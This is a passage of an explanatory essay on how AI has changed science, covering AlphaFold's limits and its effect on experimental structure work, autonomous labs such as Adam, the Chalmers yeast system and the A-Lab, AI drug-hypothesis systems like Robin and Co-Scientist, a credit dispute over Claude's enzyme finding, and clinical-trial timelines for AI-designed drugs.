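A good CASP score means a program can predict the kind of structure found in the archive. The archive often holds a single shape for a protein, though many proteins change shape as they work. Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024) reviewed AlphaFold's record on proteins that can fold in more than one way and found that it often got the alternative fold wrong, gave it low confidence, or didn't predict it at all.

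Other proteins have long stretches with no fixed shape. IUCr's *Perspective on structure predictions of disorder* notes that these stretches dominate the pictures of many proteins, especially those from organisms such as animals and plants. AlphaFold tends to give them low confidence scores, which helps biologists recognise them but doesn't describe how they move. AIhub reports that a newer method, experiment-guided AlphaFold, can model some of this movement by using additional measurements of the protein.

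AlphaFold 2 also ignored a protein's surroundings, such as a drug or metal ion attached to it. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, partly fixed this by predicting the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions. But a structure doesn't show when a cell makes a protein or what happens to the cell without it. The yeast biologist would still have to remove the gene she studies and see whether the yeast starved.

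AlphaFold also has difficulty with mutations. Changing one amino acid can ruin a protein, but it barely changes the sequence, so AlphaFold gets nearly the same input. A later program, AlphaMissense, classifies human mutations by whether they are likely to cause disease. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) credits AlphaFold with making it possible. But AlphaMissense doesn't show what the altered protein looks like, and AlphaFold 3 doesn't do so reliably. On Sciety, a site that gathers reviews of preprints, a reviewer of a 2026 study concludes that AlphaFold 3 often fails to respond to mutations known to make a protein switch folds, while its confidence stays high.

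Confident predictions can be wrong even for ordinary proteins. The structural biologist Thomas Terwilliger and his colleagues compared about 100 predictions with experimental data. Hill and Stein report that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed very confidently were meaningfully out of position. The title of the team's paper calls the predictions "valuable hypotheses" that speed up experiments but do not replace them. Terwilliger also told Berkeley Lab that the same sequence can produce more than one crystal structure. A program that predicts one structure for each sequence will miss the others.

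### What happened to laboratory work

Hill and Stein found that laboratories deposited structures in the Protein Data Bank at about the same rate after AlphaFold's release in July 2021 as before, or slightly faster. The rate should have fallen if predictions had made these experiments unnecessary. They counted 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, excluding near-duplicates and proteins from the Covid-19 virus. Laboratories weren't just finishing old projects, because more than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release.

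A count over time can't show what would have happened without AlphaFold. Hill and Stein also warn that structural biologists may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for, even if it is no longer very useful. But leading journals went on publishing these structures at a similar rate, which suggests other scientists still valued them.

The work continued partly because AlphaFold made it easier. An X-ray pattern records the strength of the scattered waves but not how their peaks line up, and researchers need both. They usually estimate the missing information by starting from the known structure of a similar protein. If nobody had measured one, they often had to use a slower method, but now they can start from a prediction. Among proteins with no similar structure in the archive, just under half of the X-ray structures had relied on this shortcut before AlphaFold, and the share rose by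 21 percentage points afterwards.

Other studies found an increase in experimental work. In the Innovation Growth Lab report *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than otherwise similar structural biologists. They caution that this is only an association. More productive researchers may have been quicker to take up AlphaFold, and the study used citations to judge who had built on it.

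Mohnen and Gans tracked 530,495 proteins to see whether deposits in the archive had grown more for those AlphaFold predicts well than for those it predicts badly. They estimate that a confident prediction of the whole protein raised deposits by 41%. The growth came from further work on proteins already in the archive, such as measuring one in a different shape or attached to another molecule. Deposits of proteins with no earlier structure didn't increase, and new folds became less common.

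The total could have stayed flat despite the 41% increase for these proteins, if laboratories moved to them from proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. Hill and Stein looked for a shift in which proteins laboratories chose and found almost none. AlphaFold's average confidence in the proteins they measured fell by one point, whereas a move towards well-predicted proteins should have raised it. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but none of these studies found that experimental work had declined.

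*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) is more optimistic about new kinds of protein. Across 245,396 entries in the archive, the share of structures from novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The fall stopped after AlphaFold's release, mainly among proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend.

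This may conflict less with Mohnen and Gans's result than it appears to. Sun and colleagues grouped proteins whose sequences were at least 70% similar, and called a protein novel if nobody had measured one from its group. But proteins that share more than 30% of their sequence almost always have the same fold. A laboratory can therefore measure a protein that is novel by this standard without finding a new fold.

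### Whether AlphaFold replaced the experiments

People commonly interpret AlphaFold's success in two ways. One is that AI replaced years of laboratory work for each protein. The other is that AI made measurements people had already taken useful for more proteins, in which case a field without a similar archive of measurements couldn't repeat the success.

The first is true for a biologist who only needs a good idea of a protein's shape. Hill and Stein describe how Andrea Pauli's laboratory had spent years studying the fusion of sperm and egg cells in zebrafish. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein that nobody had measured or linked to reproduction. This led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join up to recognise a protein on the egg. The team formed this hypothesis without first measuring Tmem81, but still ran experiments to test it.

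Many biologists seem to have benefited in this way. Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had a measured structure in 2021 with proteins that didn't. Papers on the biology of the proteins without one, including their function and role in disease, rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers on the others, but there was no such rise in early drug testing.

But AlphaFold mainly gave biologists structures they would otherwise have gone without. Measuring all 200 million predicted structures at $100,000 each would have cost $20 trillion, so most of the predictions didn't replace an experiment that anyone would have done.

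The second interpretation fits the evidence better. In *Starting at Go*, an essay for a prize awarded to AlphaFold's developers, Rothman (2023) calls their achievement extraordinary and traces it to decades of experimental work. AlphaFold learned from examples in the $13 billion archive, and tests on CASP's unpublished structures showed that it had learned well.

AlphaFold does more than look up old results, though this interpretation can make it sound that way. Manyika argues in *Introductory Notes* (2026) that AlphaFold showed AI could learn the "grammar" of biology from data. He is a senior executive at Google, which owns DeepMind, but AlphaFold's accuracy on proteins unlike those in its training set supports his claim. The other teams at CASP could use the same public archive, and the best of them still had an error almost three times as large as AlphaFold's. Yudkowsky's claim that people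 overlook much of what they could learn from their data holds up well here.

AlphaFold could not have learned this way without an archive, but an archive wasn't enough by itself. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can enable progress when a problem is clearly defined and data already exist. Predicting protein structures was unusually suitable because researchers wanted the same kind of answer for every protein, had to share their results in a common archive, and had billions of evolutionarily related sequences to compare.

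A field without an archive could still have its own AlphaFold. Scientists who have a simulation they trust can use it to generate examples, and mathematicians can have a computer check each attempt. A field that already makes plenty of measurements but leaves them scattered among laboratories could also build an archive fairly cheaply. *Structural biology data archiving* estimates that storing a structure permanently costs about 1% as much as determining it. The difficulty is much greater where the measurements don't exist, because somebody has to pay to make them.

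Structural biology may face a smaller version of this problem. New structures can help train later programs, but Mohnen and Gans point out that a laboratory gains little when its data improve someone else's AI. It may therefore run another experiment on a familiar protein rather than attempt a difficult measurement of an unfamiliar one, even if data on the unfamiliar protein would improve a future program more. Couteiral doubts that a shortage of data is the main obstacle to better predictions, and says that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, doubts it too.

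It took tens of thousands of structural biologists to build the Protein Data Bank, but scientists starting an archive in another field today could give some of the work to robots.

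## Laboratories that choose and run their own experiments

Scientists have used laboratory robots for decades, and a few groups have tried to automate the rest of the research cycle too. Ross King, who led one of the earliest of these projects, calls its robot scientist, Adam, the first machine to make new scientific discoveries in this way. Adam worked on baker's yeast.

### Adam and the missing genes

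Biologists know that yeast has certain enzymes without knowing which genes code for them. Adam's job was to find those genes. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe how it worked:

1. Adam's software searched a model of yeast metabolism, which lists the cell's chemical reactions and the genes behind them, for reactions with no known gene.
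2. It looked up genes that code for the same enzyme in other organisms, then searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match was a hypothesis.
3. It used the model to work out which nutrients should affect the growth of yeast without that gene.
4. Robots used those nutrients in growth experiments with the same design as the biologist's lysine test.
5. The software analysed the growth curves, and people or software could then add the result to the model.

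One of these hypotheses was that a gene called YER152C encodes an enzyme that helps yeast make lysine. Adam could set up as many as 1,000 experiments a day, but a typical experiment took four days.

In an earlier trial, the software had to rediscover gene functions that biologists already knew, and it chose the order of the experiments. Whelan and King's *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast* (2008) explains that it picked the experiment likely to refute the most hypotheses. Suppose there are eight equally likely hypotheses and the tests are never wrong. An experiment that checks one hypothesis gains 0.54 bits of information, while one that should show growth under four of the hypotheses and no growth under the other four gains one bit. Three experiments that each halve the list will always identify the right hypothesis, while checking one hypothesis at a time takes 4.4 experiments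 on average.

The real software also took account of what each experiment cost, according to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* reports that the software did significantly better than choosing experiments at random.

In its main study, Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the 20. People then verified three of the 12 with manual experiments. They found evidence for another six in earlier papers, but nobody had added that evidence to the databases.

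Adam also wrongly concluded that the gene YIL033C codes for glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down glutamine, after experiments with 11 nutrients seemed to fit. The gene actually codes for part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could explain the same results. Adam's model could not represent that kind of regulation, so the other explanation was not among its hypotheses, and no number of growth experiments would have led Adam to it. Sparkes and colleagues add that the gene might do both jobs.

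People had chosen Adam's problem, built the model and corrected it by hand where it conflicted with the database. They also supplied the yeast strains and maintained the equipment. Sparkes and colleagues conceded that Adam was not yet as cost-effective as human scientists.

King considers Adam the ancestor of today's AI scientists, and its successor, Eve, the ancestor of self-driving laboratories. Adam tested explanations, whereas Eve looked for chemicals that might become drugs, a kind of search that can succeed without explaining why a chemical works. Standard screening tests every chemical in a collection. Eve was designed to stop once it had found enough promising ones, then use their structures to predict which others to try. *Genesis* (2024), a paper from King's group, says an economic model showed that this was better than standard screening.

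### The Chalmers system

King and his colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have since built a system that includes a language model, described in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026). They started with a database of about 60,000 relations between yeast genes, chemicals and traits. A program searched it for patterns and wrote them as 735 logical rules. A statistical model then linked these rules to existing measurements of the amino acids inside thousands of yeast strains, each lacking one gene, which produced 1,933 hypotheses.

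For example, strains that grow badly in lithium tend to contain less arginine, an amino acid. Extra arginine might therefore protect yeast from lithium.

The system first used its language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, at this point. One agent wrote several plans for testing a hypothesis, a second picked the best, and a third translated it into instructions for the robots. Each experiment also included a different amino acid as a control, to show whether any extra nutrient would have had the same effect. The robots filled a plate, grew the yeast for 20 hours and prepared the cells for an instrument that measured the chemicals inside them. In this case, lithium cut growth by about 85%, and arginine made little difference.

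The researchers took forward hypotheses about five amino acids: arginine, glutamate, glutamine, lysine and proline.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Relations in the database | About 60,000 |
| Logical rules | 735 |
| Hypotheses, covering 16 amino acids | 1,933 |
| Hypotheses tested in the first round of experiments | 7 |
| Tested hypotheses whose predicted effect on growth appeared and was specific to the amino acid | 2 |

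Testing the hypotheses was the bottleneck. The seven experiments tested 0.4% of them. Each hypothesis had its own plate, so a laboratory that grew one plate after another without a break would need 4.4 years to test the rest.

The gap somewhat exaggerates the problem. The researchers wanted to show that the system worked, not to test everything, and some of the 1,933 hypotheses had very weak statistical support. But the system chose the seven for their strong support, and most still failed, so it would not have been safe to trust the ranking and skip the experiments. Lysine, for example, protected yeast from the stress of a sugary solution, when the hypothesis had predicted the opposite.

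The system did avoid one experiment. It had proposed that proline would make yeast more sensitive to formic acid, but an earlier experiment with formic acid had used proline as a control. The stored results showed no such effect, so the hypothesis went to the back of the queue. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that an AI would save time by finding answers in earlier observations, and this system did so with a simple database search.

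### The aminoadipate result

The best-known finding came about because glutamate did not affect yeast in formic acid as predicted, so the system looked for the chemicals inside the cells that best predicted growth. In a new experiment, it tested the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock, aminoadipate. Growth in formic acid improved by about 7% for each extra millimole per litre of aminoadipate. Brunnsåker and colleagues say nobody had shown this effect before.

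Here the machine closed the loop by using a surprising result to form a new hypothesis, which Adam could not do with YIL033C. The result itself is modest. Aminoadipate and formic acid are each very toxic to yeast, so the improvement may partly reflect a limit on how much worse the cells could get. The summary of results also lists a fall in aminoadipate inside the cells, whereas the hypothesis required a rise.

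Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the system needs no intellectual input from people beyond defining its scope and limitations. To define these, people decided to study yeast, chose what went into the database, and restricted it to traits that their equipment could measure. They also mixed stock solutions, moved some plates between machines, carried files between computers that weren't connected, and checked each plan for safety.

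The researchers point out that better robots and software could take over most of the second group of tasks. King doesn't expect them to take over the first group, at least for now. He told The Brighter Side of News, in *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them*, that people remain "essential for defining research priorities", for interpreting the wider significance of results and for ethical oversight.

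### A-Lab and its 41 new materials

The A-Lab at Berkeley makes inorganic materials by mixing and heating powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the lab attempted 58 compounds and made 41 new ones within days. The targets came from a database of crystals calculated to be stable. Robots made each sample, and software identified it from the pattern of X-rays it scattered.

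Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new, according to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026). The calculations give each element its own places in the crystal, but in a real sample two elements may share those places at random. This disordered version is a different material, and chemists may have known about it for decades.

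The ordered and disordered versions of a compound scatter X-rays in similar patterns, but the ordered one produces some extra lines. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare the data with models of both. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two thirds of the A-Lab's products were probably known disordered compounds, and that other chemists had already reported most of the rest.

The A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) replied in an *Author Correction* that "novel" had meant new to the laboratory's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They withdrew one compound that had mistakenly been included in the software's training data and reanalysed the other 40 by hand. They upheld 36 and judged four inconclusive. The official result is now 36 successes out of 57, and the paper's title now says "inorganic" materials instead of "novel" materials.

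Both sides could be right. The corrected count includes partly disordered versions of the target compounds, so the A-Lab may usually have made something close to its target without making anything new. Making 36 of 57 unfamiliar compounds in days is impressive for robots. But the laboratory was much better at making materials than at judging what it had made, and people had to find and correct the mistake.

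People also find it hard to tell whether a compound is new. Di Gianluca and colleagues themselves made samples of 34 compounds from similar databases, and counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported it before. Three met this standard. They found papers reporting three of the other compounds only after a more thorough search of the literature. One of those was already in a standard database of known crystals, although the database they had chosen targets from listed it as theoretical.

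In earlier work, one group made 15 of the 16 compounds it attempted, all from a family that chemists understand well. Another group tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. Calculations had predicted that both sets would be stable, and researchers learned how far to trust the predictions only by trying to make the compounds.

### The A-Lab at night

Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab in 2026. Robots grind, mix, bake and scan samples overnight, while an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round of experiments. The lab runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People set the direction of the research, improve the machines and still decide what to test next.

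The robots can't always recover when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. When they can't, the system alerts a graduate student, who can log in remotely, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the laboratory, says the speed has changed how people think, because researchers who wait three months for an answer lose interest in the question. His team is now installing a furnace that will record how a material changes as it heats. Previously, they saw only the ingredients and the final product. They hope the recordings will help them predict how to make new materials. Materials science lacks an archive like the one AlphaFold had, and the team is trying to build one with these recordings.

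### XtalPi's laboratory in Shenzhen

Companies are building laboratories like this on a larger scale. Mint reports that XtalPi, a Chinese drug-discovery company, has hundreds of robot arms working around the clock in Shenzhen with few people present. An AI model proposes hypotheses and directs the robots in a closed loop. A manager says that once the laboratory is running, the basic cost is electricity. XtalPi's clients include 17 of the world's 20 largest pharmaceutical companies.

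XtalPi is also building a facility with the solar panel maker JinkoSolar that the companies say will test 1,000 solar cells a day. A human researcher might make one or two prototypes a day, so the facility would match the output of 500 to 1,000 researchers. That should help a lot in finding which of thousands of recipes makes the most efficient cell, but less in finding out how well a cell works after ten years outdoors.

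The client list suggests that drug companies find the service useful, but it doesn't show how often the AI's hypotheses are right. Mint describes much of China's automated research as factory-like and aimed at quick profits, and says big scientific breakthroughs are unlikely for now.

### What robots do well and badly

Robots do best with small samples in standard containers. A plastic plate has the same shape whether it holds yeast or human cells, so the same machines can fill it, move it and photograph it. Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, uses plates with 1,536 wells and can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American. Robots also handle every sample the same way. Mint reports that robots at City University of Hong Kong made solar cells as well as people did, and far more consistently.

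Robots do worse with equipment designed for human hands. Early on, Ceder's team had to rig up a fake finger so the robots could start one of the machines. Engineers can often solve such problems by replacing the machine or rearranging the laboratory, but this takes time and works only for procedures that many experiments share.

Animal surgery is much harder to rearrange. A neuroscientist who implants an electrode in a mouse works on soft tissue that moves, bleeds and varies from one mouse to the next. She adjusts her grip by feel and changes her plan if she sees swelling. None of the laboratories above attempts anything similar. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that handle physical experiments, lists work that depends heavily on touch among the field's unresolved problems.

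Unexpected faults are difficult for a related reason. Engineers can program a robot to check for a missing plate only if they think of that fault first. Sparkes and colleagues admitted that people were better at noticing flawed plastic, faulty instruments and plates in the wrong position. Such faults reduce the number of experiments a laboratory completes. In *Why we're exploring AI Scientists* (2025), Rowstron, the chief technology officer of the British research-funding agency ARIA, lists the real, as opposed to theoretical, throughput of automated equipment among the things nobody yet knows.

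The Chalmers software could miss a discovery like Hubel and Wiesel's, because it removes any well whose growth differs too much from the others. Most such wells are probably contaminated or badly filled, and the software reports what it removes, so a person or another program could examine them later.

Sparkes and colleagues were not very worried that automation would mean fewer accidental discoveries. They argued that a lucky discovery usually comes from an experiment whose designer had not analysed all possible outcomes, and that richer models would help machines recognise unexpected results. The aminoadipate experiment gives this view some support, since the software followed up a result that contradicted its prediction. However, the software was looking for a better predictor of growth, which people had already told it to measure.

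### Whether robots remove the bottleneck

King believes that AI scientists will make science faster and cheaper, and that thousands of them could one day work together on a single problem. He thinks progress towards the goal of automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 is ahead of schedule. Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, which also builds automated laboratories, disagrees about what is holding science back. He told Scientific American that most Nobel-quality discoveries are "intelligence-limited" rather than limited by how many experiments can be run. He thinks more experiments might produce a slightly better drug, but not the next breakthrough. Beam has a commercial reason to say this, since his company sells scientific reasoning.

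For questions like the ones at Chalmers, robots could remove most of the bottleneck. The yeast would still take 20 hours to grow, but a laboratory that grew 100 plates at once could test the remaining hypotheses in about 16 days instead of 4.4 years. Whether to buy the extra incubators would then depend on their cost.

This worked because people had already turned the question into one that a robot can answer. Every hypothesis was that adding a nutrient changes how well yeast survives a stress, and every test used the same plates and measurements. People had also defined the problem for an OpenAI agent that directed robots at the company Ginkgo Bioworks. The agent had a number to improve, the cost of making a protein, like the machine-learning agents that beat human researchers when people supplied the score. After more than 36,000 reactions, it had cut that cost by 40% compared with a published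 benchmark. Scientific American notes that this shows competence at running experiments, which is not the same as insight.

Better reasoning could widen the range of questions that machines can turn into experiments. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, tested this in five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth. They let AI systems experiment with simulated instruments for up to 24 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world. But in the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither it nor Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three, and there were some laws that no model found.

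In those worlds, an experiment needed no materials, growing time or robots, so the models' reasoning must have been a large part of what held them back. This supports Beam's view that throughput isn't all that matters. Weak reasoning may not remain an obstacle, because scores had risen a lot in six months and stronger models have come out since. However, the worlds were much simpler than a real laboratory, where a strange reading may come from the sample, a drifting instrument or a spill.

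Xu and colleagues therefore recommend counting attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. A laboratory can attempt a hundred times as many experiments without confirming any more claims. The A-Lab's original paper reported 41 new materials, but if Leeman and colleagues are right, none of them were new to science.

Robots can greatly reduce the wait for experiments that are cheap, repeatable and easy to run in parallel, and they may eventually do this without a scientist in the building. They help much less when the test is slow or hard to standardise. XtalPi's robots tested hundreds of possible treatments for a form of stomach cancer on laboratory-grown tissue, but finding out whether any of these treatments helps patients will take clinical trials.

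## New medicines, from hypothesis to clinical trial

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built an AI system called Robin that takes the name of a disease, searches the literature, suggests a way to treat the disease and ranks drugs to test. People run the experiments and give Robin the data, which it uses to plan the next round. The researchers tried Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, which damages the central part of the retina and is a leading cause of blindness.

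### Robin's proposal

A layer of cells behind the retina keeps it healthy, partly by swallowing debris. The cells get worse at this with age, and they do it especially badly in people with the disease. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe how the system arrived at a drug that might help:

1. Robin reviewed 151 papers and listed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared them in pairs, and the winning idea was to make the cells swallow more.
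2. Robin reviewed about 400 more papers, proposed 30 drugs and ranked them in the same way.
3. The researchers tested the top five. They gave each drug to cells in a dish for an hour, added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the glow three hours later.
4. A compound called Y-27632 worked. It blocks ROCK enzymes, which help control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin suggested checking which genes the treated cells were using, and its analysis found a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene that helps cells get rid of fats.
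5. Robin proposed more drugs and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

The researchers did more than follow Robin's instructions. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of real light-sensing cells, but the team used beads because they were easier to get. Robin's plans were also too vague to carry out in the lab, so the researchers had to work out the details. Its data analysis relied heavily on prompts that experts wrote.

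Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues note that analysts can reasonably differ over which cells to count. For example, counting only the brightest cells can give a much larger ratio than averaging over all of them. Both analyses found more swallowing with ripasudil than with the control, but anyone deciding whether to fund a trial would want to know which figure was more accurate.

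It is also unclear how much Robin's ranking helped. A commenter on Blekhman's essay suggests testing a few low-ranked drugs alongside the top-ranked ones. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the top five were better than five picked at random from the 30.

The idea was only slightly new. One of the papers Robin found had already reported that Y-27632 helps these cells swallow more, and other scientists had suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of the disease. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the FutureHouse team says the discovery is not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo.

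FutureHouse (2025) later reported further support from human retinal cells closer to those in the eye. Robin also proposed KL001, an experimental drug that nobody has given to people. Both candidates would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia. Ripasudil's safety record as a glaucoma drug should help, but researchers would have to show that enough of it reaches the back of the eye, that the disease slows when retinal cells swallow more debris, and that patients keep more of their sight.

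### Google's Co-Scientist

Google DeepMind (2026) calls its Co-Scientist system a "collaborative AI partner" for developing hypotheses. Several copies of the Gemini model propose, criticise and compare ideas, and revise the best. Unlike Robin, Co-Scientist concentrates on hypotheses and leaves most of the data analysis to others. Researchers set the goal and choose which proposals to test.

*When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes two sets of laboratory tests. In the first, Co-Scientist suggested compounds for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and researchers tested some of them on four lines of leukaemia cells and one line of non-cancerous cells. One compound, KIRA6, worked well against one leukaemia line and less well against two others. In the second, researchers tested 25 drugs for liver scarring on organoids, small clumps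 of tissue that reproduce some features of a liver. Co-Scientist had recommended three drugs of one type, and two of them reduced scarring.

The organoids contained several kinds of cell, so they were a more realistic test than Robin's single layer. But two successes out of three is a very small sample, and an organoid has no immune system or bloodstream to complicate the result. Both systems have produced reasonable candidates for the next experiment, but many drugs that looked just as good in a dish have later failed in patients.

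### The enzyme that two groups say they found

Some medicines begin with a biologist noticing something odd in nature. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, the system behind gene-editing treatments, as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had made a similar find "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

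Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes, and chose 20 to study more closely. One agent noticed a repeating pattern beside one of the genes, in a virus that infects bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that each repeat is about 200 letters long and that the repeats are very active during infection. The researchers named the system ART. Nobody yet knows what it does or whether it can edit genes.

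Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same system. He also said his team had been sharing its research with Claude (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

Mestre told CNN that he put drafts of his dissertation into his private Claude account. He says in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that he is not claiming Anthropic deliberately took the work, and that he could not prove it did. He suspects instead that the search relied on more human direction and earlier knowledge than the announcement implied. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic denies training the model on users' conversations, and that there is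 no established evidence that it used Mestre's work.

Even if Anthropic is right about the training data, it's hard to say who deserves the credit. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier researchers had already identified the enzyme, so its claim concerns the repeats beside it. According to NDTV, Mestre says his team had been studying the system for years, so he may have noticed the repeats first, but he hadn't published. Anthropic's staff chose the kind of enzyme to look for, and the biologist Ilya Finkelstein points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. A Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system, as Amodei acknowledged in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. If another laboratory works out what ART does, that laboratory may deserve most of the credit for any treatment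 that follows.

According to Yoon and colleagues, records of the search show Claude reading the DNA and recognising the repeats, which suggests that it didn't simply recall the answer. But the records can't show whether something in its training made it more likely to find those repeats interesting. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre shared his work. If that model also found ART, his conversations weren't necessary for the discovery. If it didn't, that might just be because the older model is less capable.

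### Three phases of trials

After tests in cells and animals, a new drug usually goes through three phases of trials in people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives typical sizes for each. Phase 1 tests for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. A regulator then reviews the evidence.

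*Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the trade association BIO and two data companies, shows how long each stage of clinical development takes and how many drugs get through it.

| Stage | Average length (years) | Share of drugs that advance | Left from an initial 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 52.0% | 52 |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 28.9% | 15 |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 57.8% | 9 |
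| Regulatory review | 1.3 | 90.6% | 8 |

The stages take 10.5 years in total, and 7.9% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 are approved. Phase 2 eliminates the largest share because it is often the first real test of whether the hypothesis about the disease holds in people.

Much of the time goes on finding patients and waiting to see what happens to them. In advanced dry macular degeneration, patches of the retina die and the patches slowly spread. Suppose they grow by 2 square millimetres a year on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between patients, and that a new drug slows this by 20%, or 0.4 square millimetres. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm), the number of patients needed in each group is about

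n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the drug's effect. Here n is 16 × (1.5/0.4)², or 225, so a trial with a drug group and a placebo group needs 450 people. If clinics enrol 20 a month, recruitment takes 22.5 months, and the last patient then needs a year of follow-up. The trial lasts almost three years. A drug with half the effect would need four times as many patients.

Biomedical AI has to learn from feedback that Zitnik describes as sparse, delayed and noisy. By BIO's averages, it would take almost six years from the start of Phase 1 to learn whether a drug aimed at a new target proposed by AI had passed Phase 2. A failure could mean that the target was wrong, the dose was too low or the patients were too ill to benefit. Zitnik suggests that AI systems keep a record linking every result to the hypothesis behind it, while scientists choose which experiments to run.

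An AI might eventually choose the doses, plan the trial and analyse the results as well as any scientist, but the trial would still need hundreds of people to take the drug.

### How AI-designed drugs have done

The best evidence that AI can produce useful drugs comes from trials. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase 1, of which 21 (88%) succeeded. The usual rate is 52%, which would very rarely produce that many successes by chance. But Phase 1 mostly tests safety. Of the ten molecules that had completed Phase 2, four succeeded. At the usual Phase 2 success rate of 28.9%, four or more of ten would succeed about a third of the time.

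Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is a stronger case than most because AI helped to find both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico and its partners tested it on 71 patients for 12 weeks and published the results in Nature Medicine in 2025. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. This is encouraging, but those two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, and the trial was mainly a test of safety.

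Zasocitinib has got further. In December 2025, its owner, Takeda, announced that the drug had beaten placebo in two Phase 3 trials for psoriasis. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with software from Schrödinger that combines physics simulations and machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition. The software helped to find a good molecule, but people already knew the target would work because doctors were using another drug that blocks the same protein.

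REC-994, the drug most like Robin's candidate, did worse. Recursion chose this existing compound partly because of how it changed the appearance of diseased cells, and tested it on patients with abnormal blood vessels in the brain. After a year, scans showed a possible benefit at the higher dose, but longer follow-up did not confirm it. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, is much more optimistic. He argues that new drugs will increasingly come from patterns in enormous datasets, without anyone needing to understand why the drugs work, and that robots will run trial-and-error experiments around the clock. He may be right about how companies will find drugs. But REC-994 shows why a drug found through a pattern in cells still has to succeed in a clinical trial, and robots can't run trials on millions of patients.

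### How much time faster discovery saves

As a simple model, suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four of them before trials begin. If AI reduced those four years to nothing, the drug would take six years, making development about 1.67 times as fast.

Real figures give a similar answer. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) estimates that companies take about 5.5 years to get from a chosen target to a drug ready for trials. Adding BIO's 10.5 years gives a total of 16 years.

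| Time before trials | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years (ordinary) | 16 years | 1 |
| 2.5 years | 13 years | 1.23 |
| None | 10.5 years | 1.52 |

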